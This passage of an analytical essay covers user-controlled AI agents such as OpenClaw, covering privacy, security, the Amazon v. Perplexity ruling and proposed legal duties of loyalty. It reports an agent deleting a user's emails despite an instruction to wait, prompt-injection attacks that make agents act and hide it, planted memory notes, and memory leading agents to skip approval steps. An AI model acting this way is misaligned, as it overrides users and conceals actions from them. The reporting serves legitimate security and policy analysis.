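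Much of this information leaves the machine anyway. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, the program keeps its sessions, memory and settings locally, but anything sent to a hosted model goes to the company that runs it, and chat platforms store messages on their own servers. An unofficial guide, ClawDocs' *Privacy & Compliance*, explains that each call to the model includes the full system prompt and the conversation so far. A traveller who uses Claude or GPT therefore sends the contents of USER.md to Anthropic or OpenAI with every call.

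### Who uses it and who pays for it

OpenClaw went viral in January 2026 and within weeks had passed 100,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on GitHub. By April it had over 346,000 stars and 3.2 million users, according to *Context-maxxing* (Taylor and Krishna, 2026), a working paper from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The user count comes from the blog of a company that hosts OpenClaw, so it is only a rough guide. Version 2.0 followed at the end of August, with simpler installation and changes to memory and security, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

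Even if the figure is right, Muse attracted three times as many people in six weeks. OpenClaw may also have lost ground to its rival Hermes Agent. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation* reports that OpenClaw slipped from second to about fourth place on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, as Hermes Agent rose.

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, but an independent non-profit foundation now runs OpenClaw. The project's maintainers write that the foundation is funded by donations and sells nothing. They contrast it with Nous Research, the venture-funded company behind Hermes Agent, which sells subscriptions for $20 to $200 a month. The maintainers have an obvious interest in the comparison, and their own donors include OpenAI, Amazon and Tencent, which all sell AI services. Still, the foundation doesn't receive users' prompts, and a donor who wanted to influence bookings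 would have to get the change into code that anyone can read.

### Three ways to run the model

A user who runs the software at home can rent a model or download an open-weight one, whose developer has published the weights, the numbers set during training. A third option is an attested private cloud, where a company runs the agent on a machine that the company can't look inside.

Attestation is how the user checks that machine from a distance. It usually works like this:

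1. The processor encrypts the memory the agent uses, so the company that owns the machine can't read it.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version outsiders have inspected.
4. If they match, the device sends the user's data in a form that only that software can decrypt.

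OpenAlternative's *IronClaw* lists one agent that runs in such an environment, on a service called NEAR AI Cloud, and hides the user's credentials from the model. The model therefore can't reveal the user's passwords, although someone who tricks the agent might still get it to use the user's accounts.

| | Local software, rented model | Local software, open-weight model | Attested private cloud |
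|---|---|---|---|
| Who else can see what the model receives | The model's provider | Nobody | Nobody, if the chip's protection holds |
| Who writes the instructions | The user, plus anything the provider adds | The user | Usually the company that offers the service |
| Who could have biased the model | The provider | The developer who released it | Whoever trained it |
| Who handles security | Mostly the user | The user | Mostly the company |

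In all three, the booking site and the hotel still see whatever the agent sends them.

The provider of a rented model has less reason to steer the traveller than an operator that takes commissions does. It charges by the amount of text the model processes, so it earns the same whichever hotel the traveller books, though it earns more when the agent takes longer. The provider's main advantage over the user is the data it can see, and contracts limit how it uses that data. Taylor and Krishna note that AI companies usually exclude paying developers' data from training but train on free users' chats by default.

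An attested cloud protects privacy better than it prevents steering, because the company can still choose the agent's instructions. Attestation could help with steering if the fingerprint also covered the instructions and the company published them. Outsiders could then search them for a sponsor's name, which they can't do with an ordinary hosted agent. The check would miss anything the software downloaded after it started. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections, often with physical access to the machine.

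### What an open-weight model costs

The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best commercial ones.

Few people can run such a model at home. Hardware Corner's *OpenClaw (local)* lists Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, among those that need several graphics processors or a computer with 512 GB of memory. Its trillion parameters take up 500 GB even when compressed to four bits each. OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers, or equivalent hardware, to run an agent comfortably. That costs about $30,000 or more, enough for 125 years of a $20 monthly subscription. If steering costs the traveller $25 on each of four bookings a year, avoiding it would save $100 a year, and the machines would take 300 years to pay for themselves.

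Most home computers can run only much smaller models. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends a model with 27 billion parameters for a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and one with 4 billion for a card with 6 to 8 GB. The larger model is less than 3% of the size of Kimi K2.5, so the three-month gap doesn't apply to it. Hardware Corner expects the biggest models to be much better at avoiding errors with tools and keeping track of long tasks, which are the skills an agent needs most.

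A cheaper compromise is to rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. The host can read the traveller's prompts, but it didn't train the model, and the traveller can switch hosts and keep the same model. With a closed model, other companies can offer the same weights only on terms the provider accepts.

Users who want complete privacy also have to check their settings. OpenClaw's guide advises keeping a hosted model configured as a fallback, so if the home machine fails, the next request may go to an AI company. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Run an OpenClaw Agent* (2026) recommends both a local model and a network rule that blocks calls to outside models.

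### Biases that come with the weights

Running the model at home removes the outside operator and the model provider, but not any preferences the model acquired in training. The commercial models that Chu and Hou tested favoured the brand they recognised. Developers train open-weight models on much of the same public text, so those models may well have the same bias.

Open-weight models are also easy for a seller to influence. The models that gave away unnecessary details on Liu's altered checkout form were all downloadable, and a traveller who ran one at home could face the same kind of form.

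Publishing the weights makes such preferences easier to measure, although nobody can yet find a preference for one hotel chain by inspecting the weights themselves. A consumer group with one good machine could collect the few thousand answers needed to detect a modest bias. The results would apply to everyone running the same weights with similar instructions, and would stay valid because those weights don't change, whereas a company can replace a hosted model at any time. Users with enough skill can also retrain an open-weight model to reduce a bias they find.

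### Does controlling the context give people more agency?

Taylor and Krishna make a broader case for programs like OpenClaw. They focus on what they call cognitive agency, the capacity to think and act with AI in ways that support a person's control, effectiveness and growing skill. A model doesn't accumulate knowledge about its user by itself, so the quality of its help depends on the context it receives. They argue that whoever controls that context shapes how people think with the model. They use the term "context-maxxing" for building up context in files one owns.

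Taylor and Krishna cite studies in which people using ordinary chatbots were less mentally engaged, remembered less of the material and performed worse afterwards without help. Other studies found better results when people had more control over the interaction. In one experiment, prompts that made users plan and evaluate their work reversed the loss of critical thinking. Taylor and Krishna infer from this evidence that control over context may partly determine whether AI helps or harms its users.

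Taylor and Krishna acknowledge that the experiments all used conventional chatbots, and they call for research on whether the way people receive AI changes their agency. This gap is large because someone can use a planning prompt in ChatGPT just as well as in OpenClaw, so the experiment is evidence for better prompts, not for keeping files on one's own disk. People who install OpenClaw probably also think more carefully about AI than most, so simply comparing them with chatbot users would be misleading. Taylor and Krishna belong to the community they describe and used OpenClaw to help draft the paper.

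The argument is more convincing about control than about its effects on thinking. A person using OpenClaw can read the agent's instructions, change them and take them to another model. Taylor and Krishna limit the claim about control to data, memory and context, and leave open how to monitor and restrain the models and agents that use them.

### When the agent turns against its user

An agent can harm its user even if nobody has tried to make it disloyal. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting emails from her inbox, although she had told it to wait for her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. By her account, the inbox was so large that the program condensed the conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. OpenClaw's developers advise users to put lasting instructions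 in the agent's files rather than in the chat, which should reduce this risk, but the model may still fail to follow a written rule. The program can also require approval before the agent runs a command, but this setting is off by default.

Strangers can exploit the same access. An OpenClaw agent may have access to its user's mail, files and accounts, and it regularly reads text that other people wrote. In February, Koi Security checked 2,857 add-ons in ClawHub, the project's public registry, and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. Many tried to steal passwords and other data. ClawHub now scans add-ons, but OpenClaw's maintainers concede that users can sometimes install one, after a warning, before the scan has finished. Plugins that run inside the main program have no sandbox to limit what they can reach.

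Prompt injection doesn't require the user to install anything. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a public competition in 2026 with 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 140 tries for an even chance of success against Claude and eight against Gemini. Stronger models have appeared since, but according to the same guide, attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten some of the best defences more than 80% of the time.

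Smaller models are easier to trick, and local models lack the filters that commercial providers apply. So although AI companies receive the least data from the models most people can afford to run at home, these models are also the most vulnerable to manipulation by others.

An injection can also keep affecting the agent after it leaves the page that carried it. For example, the agent might save a false note that the traveller has approved a certain hotel for all future trips, and the program may then load that note in every later session. A user who checks memory stored in plain text files is more likely to find the note than someone whose operator hides the memory. Deleting it may not be enough, because OpenClaw's command for forgetting a memory leaves the original transcripts and any outside copies in place.

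By 27 August 2026, OpenClaw had published 647 security advisories. Its maintainers warn against using this number as a safety score, since it partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws and how openly the project reports them. But it does indicate how much a home user has to keep up with. NVIDIA strongly recommends running the agent on a separate machine that holds only the data it needs, and adds that nobody can eliminate all the risk. That advice is sound but limits what the agent can do, since it can't sort the user's real inbox without access to it.

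The research firm Gartner advised companies to block OpenClaw except on isolated test machines, according to ClawDocs. In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted its use on office computers in government agencies and state-run companies because of the security risks, Bloomberg reported. At about the same time, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were encouraging businesses to adopt it, and Tencent and Baidu had built it into their apps. The restrictions were meant to protect official data, so they are evidence about OpenClaw's security rather than about whether it serves its users.

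### True memories can cause trouble too

*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent uses its memories only where they belong. OpenClaw, like most agents, can search its memory for entries similar in meaning to the request, but a similar entry may be the wrong one to use. For example, if the user asks for a letter to their employer about time off, the search might return a note about the user's illness even if it doesn't belong in the letter.

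The researchers put notes into OpenClaw's memory folder and gave the agent related tasks. They did this with six models, from the small Qwen-3-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first three tests below, the notes came from an honest user. In the last, a malicious user planted an innocent-looking background story to make a later harmful request seem legitimate.

| Failure | Without memory | With OpenClaw's memory |
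|---|---|---|
| Used facts from an unrelated part of the user's life | Not applicable | 31% |
| Deferred to the user's beliefs instead of giving an objective answer | 19% | 44% |
| Chose less safe settings for a task | 39% | 61% |
| Helped with a harmful request | 3% | 20% |

These are averages across the six models, which differed widely. In the settings test, a note that the user was impatient might lead the agent to skip an approval step in an important work task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate on this test rose from 23% without memory to 77% with it, while GPT-5.1's rose only from 29% to 37%. The rates without memory were already high, so memory made an existing problem worse.

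The last result shows that a planted note can change what the model agrees to do later. The user was the attacker, so the result doesn't directly measure danger to the user, but an outsider who got a note into the folder might achieve something similar.

Zhang and colleagues also built MemGate, a filter that sits between the memory search and the model and holds back entries that don't suit the task. With GPT-4o-mini in OpenClaw, it reduced the use of unrelated facts from 27.0% to 3.5% and help with harmful requests from 16.8% to 4.4%. The agent's score on a general memory test rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8, so the filter still let useful entries through. GPT-4o-mini also generated the filter's training examples and judged most of the failures, so the improvement may be smaller with other models and judges. The filter is only 35 MB and its code is public, so an OpenClaw user could add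 it now, whereas a Muse user would have to wait for Meta to add it.

### Professional security or no conflict of interest?

Even a company that steers its users to earn commissions wants to protect them from thieves. It can watch for attacks across millions of accounts and fix a flaw for everyone at once. A person who runs their own agent has no outside operator profiting from their bookings, but also has no security team.

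Suppose running the agent at home would save the traveller the $100 a year that steering costs them, and a serious break-in would cost $5,000 in stolen money and wasted time. If self-hosting raised the yearly chance of a break-in by more than two percentage points, the traveller would be worse off, even before counting the hours spent on updates. These numbers are invented, and the true risk is unknown. Large operators have weaknesses too, and one breach could expose millions of people. But with malicious add-ons in the registry and the main protections off by default, it seems easy for an inexperienced user's added risk to exceed two points.

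The balance changes for larger decisions. One piece of steered advice from an agent that helps choose a mortgage or a pension could cost the user thousands of dollars, and the agent needs less access. The user could give it the relevant figures, turn off its tools and let it compare offers without connecting it to a bank account or an inbox. According to OpenClaw's guide, smaller models are usually fine when the agent only chats and receives text the user trusts. Offers copied from lenders' websites wouldn't count as trusted text, but with the agent's tools off, an instruction planted in them could at worst distort the advice.

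For jobs that need tools, the guide suggests splitting the agent in two. One part reads emails and web pages but can't act. It passes a summary to a second part, which can. This reduces what an attacker can do, although a misleading summary can still get through. A cooperative or consumer group could set this up once, pay professionals to maintain it and run it for its members on an attested cloud. Members would again depend on an operator, but it would take no commissions and couldn't read their mail.

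## Can platforms shut out a user's own agent?

An agent that runs on a traveller's own computer, or that a cooperative runs without taking commissions, still has to book a room on someone else's website. It needs data from the site, such as past bookings and the rooms on offer. It also needs permission to sign in to the traveller's account, fill in the form and pay. A personal data store can hold copies of some of this data, but it can't supply the permission.

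The main legal test of whether a site can refuse a user's agent is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an American AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account.

### How the dispute began

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed to use its store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Browsers normally send each website a short label that identifies them. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising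 Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them.

Amazon sued Perplexity over its shopping tool on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Before the suit, Perplexity had accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

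On 9 March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. Users had given the assistant permission, but the court considered Amazon's refusal decisive. The court followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under this precedent a platform can revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, paused the order about a week later (Weld, *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*, 2026) and threw it out on 4 August.

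### Who accessed Amazon's computers?

The appeals court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company, and the court held that the assistant is only a tool. The court didn't decide whether a user's permission is enough.

That left the user and Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes how the assistant works:

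1. The user asks the assistant to find or buy something.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page in the user's browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for the next step.
4. The user's browser carries them out on Amazon's site.

Only the browser contacts Amazon. Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity sent Amazon no direct requests, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. When a criminal law is ambiguous, American courts prefer the reading that favours the accused.

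The court compared Comet with two earlier products:

| Product | How it reached the platform | Outcome under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | The company's own systems caused messages to appear on Facebook | The company broke the law once Facebook had told it to stop |
| BrandTotal | A browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer | The extension didn't access Meta's servers |
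| Comet's assistant | The user's browser followed instructions from Perplexity's servers | The user accessed Amazon, so Perplexity probably didn't break the law |

The court was ruling on a temporary order, so it judged only who was likely to win on the evidence so far. The ruling also has little to do with loyalty. Perplexity's servers choose each step and receive pictures of the user's account, which the company says it deletes within 30 days. Even if those servers steered shoppers towards a sponsor, the connection to Amazon would still run through the user's browser.

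### Agents that run on a company's servers

The court left open whether a company would count as accessing the site itself if it controlled its agent more closely or if its servers contacted the website directly. Many agents contact websites through the company's servers. Zefang Wu points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that ChatGPT's agent, for instance, browses on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. Its requests come from OpenAI, so it looks more like Power Ventures than like Comet.

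The ruling therefore gives people who run an agent at home an advantage unrelated to privacy. A traveller's copy of OpenClaw contacts the booking site from the traveller's own laptop. A cooperative that hosted OpenClaw for its members would be in a weaker position, even though its agent might be just as loyal and much better protected against thieves. Home users aren't entirely safe either, because the court suggested that an agent's autonomy might matter, and OpenClaw can start tasks by itself.

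Wu thinks the location of the software is a poor test and proposes that courts ask whose task the agent is carrying out. They would presume that an agent acting for its user has the user's right to enter, wherever it runs. The platform could overturn this presumption by showing that the provider had used the visit for its own purposes, for example by copying prices for a database it planned to sell while searching for the traveller's hotel.

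This would be fairer to cooperatives, and it would make access depend on a kind of loyalty. But only the platform could invoke the exception, and it would have no reason to object to some kinds of disloyalty. A booking site that earns more from the $205 room than the $180 one won't complain when an agent picks the $205 room to earn the commission.

### What platforms can still do

The court said in a footnote that its decision didn't stop Amazon from controlling access through its terms of service. It also left open claims under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass. An earlier case suggests that these options could matter. The data company hiQ won a ruling from the same court that collecting public LinkedIn profiles didn't breach the CFAA. LinkedIn then pursued hiQ for breach of contract, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, as Ropes & Gray recounts.

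Contracts also bind users. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users instead. Amazon seems unlikely to sue a shopper, but it could easily close the shopper's account. Wu notes that Amazon's terms allow this and that nothing in the court record suggests Amazon has done it to anyone using Comet. The threat alone could discourage people from using an agent. For example, a traveller with years of hotel loyalty points might not risk losing them to save $25.

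A platform's simplest option is to block the agent. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear its case against Perplexity, according to FindLaw. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later Amazon began blocking Meta's shopping agent, Muse, less than two weeks after its launch. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the terms they had agreed to. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

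On 21 September Amazon also filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity. Constantin reports that the new version relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's servers did. Because the August ruling depends on how Comet connects to Amazon, proof that Perplexity's servers had contacted the store directly would weaken the ruling considerably.

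The August ruling means that Perplexity probably doesn't commit computer fraud if its agent gets through Amazon's block, but it doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. A large company has the resources to keep finding ways around a block. Someone running OpenClaw at home depends on volunteers to find them, and may lose their account if the site detects the agent.

### What each side has at stake

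The appeals court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." If every site could veto outside agents, people would have to shop by hand or use the site's own agent, whose recommendations the site controls. The Knight Institute warned the court in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools to study platforms.

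Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, collects account data and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Some of Amazon's concern is reasonable, because a shop that can't tell a customer's agent from a thief's program will find fraud harder to stop, and even a legitimate agent is vulnerable to prompt injection. But the appeals court found Amazon's security evidence against Perplexity unconvincing.

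Automated visits also cost platforms money. Amazon says it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's traffic. A traveller might look at ten rooms before booking, while an agent that lists every suitable room might open 200, so the booking site would serve twenty times as many pages for the same sale.

Amazon also has a less sympathetic reason to shut out agents, which is that they can bypass its ads. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. The more loyal an agent is to its user, the less a sponsored listing is worth. Amazon also argued that Comet's assistant might not choose the best product or price for its user, but the court considered this weak and abstract as evidence of harm to Amazon. Wu adds that Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' sites.

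A possible compromise is to require agents to identify themselves. This would let sites trace fraud and limit excessive traffic, but also treat agents differently from people. A booking site could show an identified agent higher prices, or a form with extra "recommended" fields like those in Liu's experiment. An agent might therefore serve its user better by staying anonymous, unless the law also stopped sites from discriminating against agents.

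Some companies are negotiating access instead. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, lets agents find products and pay through its systems, and OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have published a standard for agents' purchases. These arrangements give sites more control over security, but also let them set commercial terms. A booking site might admit only agents that show its sponsored rooms, or pay a commission to the operators of the agents it admits. Either would bring back the conflict of interest that a user-controlled agent is meant to avoid.

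### The EU's rule on continuous portability

European law goes further than American law in making platforms share data. The GDPR lets people take a copy of their data, but an agent using last month's copy would miss yesterday's booking. Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, to give users free, continuous, real-time access to the data they provide and the data their activity generates. Users can also authorise another company to receive the data directly.

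The duty has applied since March 2024. By the end of 2025, the European Commission had named seven companies as gatekeepers, including Amazon and Booking, the owner of Booking.com. A traveller in the EU could therefore let an agent follow their searches and reservations on Booking.com without giving it their password. Similar access to Amazon's data would help with the company's complaint that outside agents ignore its data on a shopper's history.

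In practice, the gatekeeper designs the connection. Google vets an app before letting it request fresh copies of a user's data for a limited period. Vetting keeps out some data thieves, but it also burdens volunteer projects and small cooperatives. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA, but neither fine concerned portability. That October, the Commission and Europe's data protection authorities published draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR apply together.

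No one seems to have published figures on how many personal agents or data stores use these connections. Even heavy use would solve only part of the problem, because Article 6(9) gives an agent the right to read a user's reservations but not to make one. Article 6(7) of the DMA makes gatekeepers open features of their operating systems and virtual assistants to competitors. That could help an agent work on a phone, but it doesn't oblige a shop to take the agent's order.

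### Open banking covers reading and paying

A similar dispute arose earlier in banking, when budgeting apps asked customers for their banking passwords and logged in as them. Some American banks blocked the apps, citing security and the load on their servers. In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, lets companies read a customer's payment accounts under one kind of licence and start payments from them under another. The bank can't require the company to sign a contract first. The customer confirms their identity with the bank, and the company must identify itself each time it connects.

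This gives banks the identification that Amazon wants from agents, but not the right to refuse access at will. A bank can refuse a licensed company only for justified reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on replacement rules that would also give customers a dashboard for seeing and withdrawing permissions.

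Britain has a similar system, which had about 15 million users by mid-2025, more than seven years after it began. That is far more than any personal data store has attracted, probably because people used it for specific tasks such as budgeting and paying bills.

In the US, a 2010 law gives consumers a right to their financial data, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued detailed rules in October 2024. Banks sued, and the CFPB decided to rewrite the rules. In October 2025 a federal court barred it from enforcing them until the rewrite was finished. By then, JPMorgan Chase had persuaded the data company Plaid to pay for access to the bank's customer accounts. An operator that has to pay such fees needs to recover them, and could do so through commissions.

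Plaid's service for ChatGPT users is the clearest example of a personal agent using these connections, though the data go to OpenAI rather than to a store the user controls. Open banking rules require a company to be secure and have the customer's consent, but they don't require its advice to be loyal. Under these rules, someone running OpenClaw at home in Europe usually has to connect through a licensed company, because individuals don't hold the licences.

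| Service | Does the law make it share data with an agent? | Does the law make it let an agent act? |
|---|---|---|
| American online shop | Some states require a copy on request | No |
| Gatekeeper in the EU | Yes, continuously | Not for purchases or bookings |
| Bank in the EU or UK | Yes, for payment accounts | Yes, for payments |
| American bank | The 2010 law says so, but a court has blocked the detailed rules | No general duty |

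A traveller in Europe could therefore have an agent that reads past reservations from Booking.com and pays from a bank account, both with legal support. But the agent has to reserve the $180 room before it pays, and the booking site can still block it from doing so.

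## What would a legal duty of loyalty add?

Even if every booking site had to give a traveller's agent access, the agent could still choose the $205 room for the $12 commission. Rules on portability and open banking determine who can have the data and who can use an account. A duty of loyalty, which is a legal obligation to put another person's interests before one's own within a relationship, would govern what the agent's operator does with that access.

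Some legal scholars prefer to regulate operators' conduct because controlling data takes work that falls on the user. In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), the American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argued that consent works best when people rarely have to give it, can picture the harm and have a reason to take the choice seriously. Those conditions are much harder to meet when a user must decide before each trip which entries an agent may read.

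A rule about conduct also covers steering that needs no stored data. In the flight experiments, models favoured sponsors when they had only the information in the request. Such a rule would also protect someone like Ben, who keeps his records to himself but whose tastes an operator can guess from Ana's.

### Information fiduciaries and the duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, as lawyers must for their clients and trustees for their beneficiaries. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argued that online companies resemble these fiduciaries because people have to reveal a lot about themselves to use the service and can't easily check what the company does with that information. He proposed that such companies owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He also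 wanted rules that would survive a free speech challenge, and American law can already stop a lawyer from revealing a client's secrets because of the relationship between them.

The duties would be lighter than a doctor's. Companies could still sell advertising, but they couldn't use people's trust against them. In *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (2016), Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard gave an example similar to the hotel commission. A map service shouldn't call a route the best one because a pancake restaurant along the way paid the service $20.

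Richards and Hartzog went further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them, and would add narrower rules for particular activities, such as personalisation and attempts to influence people. Because the rule covers design, it would apply to an operator that tells its agent to search only sites that pay commissions, even if the traveller's data never left a personal store.

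### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, must already act for the benefit of the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that a duty to users would often conflict with this existing duty.

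Khan and Pozen also argued that the duty would leave the business model intact. A doctor earns money by treating patients, but a company that relies on targeted advertising earns money by collecting data and holding people's attention. Such a company could hardly operate under a strict duty, and a duty loose enough to let it carry on would do little for users. They feared that the idea would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or banning some ways of making money.

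Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a statute protecting users would limit them just as a pollution law does. Andrew Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), likewise argued that corporate law allows companies to have duties to users. Genasci Smith and colleagues point to healthcare and finance, where companies' duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. These replies seem right about a duty that Congress imposes, but they apply less well to a voluntary promise, which a board can withdraw when it becomes expensive.

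The objection about business models is harder to answer, and its strength depends on how the operator earns its money. Suppose an operator gets $240 a year from a traveller's subscription and $48 in commissions for steering four bookings. A duty of loyalty would cost it the commissions, a sixth of its revenue, which it could survive. An operator that gives its agent away and lives on commissions might have to start charging or close. Subscribers would therefore gain most easily, while some people who can't pay might lose their agent.

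### Who would owe the duty?

In an August 2026 Stanford brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues propose imposing the duty on both the company that trained the model and the company that runs the agent. Placing it on the software would achieve nothing, because software has no money to pay damages. The duty would apply only while an agent acts with its user's authority, and only within the task. They take this limit from a 1974 American law on employee benefit plans, which makes people fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions.

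Their proposal contains at least four obligations:

1. Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee.
2. Don't let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or its partners' in ways that materially undermine their interests.
3. Use data from the task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
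4. Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, or any action in sensitive areas that the law lists.

They don't think disclosure is enough, because the user may never see the options that the agent passed over. The traveller wouldn't learn about the $180 room from a notice that "we may earn a commission". The second obligation depends heavily on the meaning of "materially". A court might decide that $25 on one booking is too little to count, even though it adds up to $25 million over a million bookings.

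The third obligation resembles the rule that a lawyer who trades shares using a client's secrets commits a breach even if the client loses nothing. The obligation's exception for consent is a weakness, because Ana could agree to let an operator train on her bookings, and the operator could then use them to make guesses about Ben.

Existing agency law doesn't create these obligations. The legal definition that Consumer Reports quotes requires one person to agree to act for another and under the other's control. Software can't agree to anything, so the law treats it as the user's tool. The company operating the software could agree, but Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to consider it the user's agent, because users don't directly control what the company does. Agency law therefore offers a model for the duty, but lawmakers or regulators would have to impose it.

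Operators could also accept the duty by contract, but so far they haven't. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April and found none that accepted defined duties of loyalty. Paying for a better plan generally didn't change this. Companies that sell software to law firms often accept limited duties, because the firms might otherwise lose the legal protection for confidential communications with clients. Companies will make such promises when buyers insist, but a traveller who clicks "agree" has no comparable bargaining power.

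Lawsuits by users wouldn't be enough to enforce the duty. The traveller who paid $205 doesn't know about the cheaper room, and wouldn't go to court over $25 anyway. A class action could combine many small claims, but someone would first have to notice the steering. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want regulators involved. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines call for disclosing payments that affect an endorsement. But the 2024 AI cases that Genasci Smith and colleagues cite concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about an AI lawyer.

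They also want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including when an agent books an expensive partner hotel. That should work better for accidents than for deliberate steering, because a company that steered users deliberately would have to report its own misconduct. Their framework would also start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, so it might not cover hotel commissions for years.

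### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released on 29 June by the office of the American senator Mark Warner, would cover shopping and travel from the start. It would forbid an agent to manage a user's affairs in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". A custodial user agent is software that a user has authorised to deal with a large online platform for them.

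The draft also prohibits actions that cause foreseeable harm to the user or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. An agent must take reasonable care and keep real-time records of its actions, which the user can ask to see. It can't sell the user's data or use it for advertising or profiling. Users can't waive these duties, even by consenting, so the draft is stricter than the Stanford proposal on this point. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, expects the duties to push companies away from advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees. That partly answers Khan and Pozen, because a ban on these uses of data would change the business model.

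The main rule is oddly worded. It forbids benefits to the agent, which the draft defines as software, but the $12 commission benefits the operator. A court would probably read the rule as covering the operator too, and the rules on foreseeable harm and reasonable expectations might cover the $205 booking anyway. The draft also places the duties on the software and requires its provider only to take "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance. It holds the provider responsible for a pattern of violations, but not clearly for a single one.

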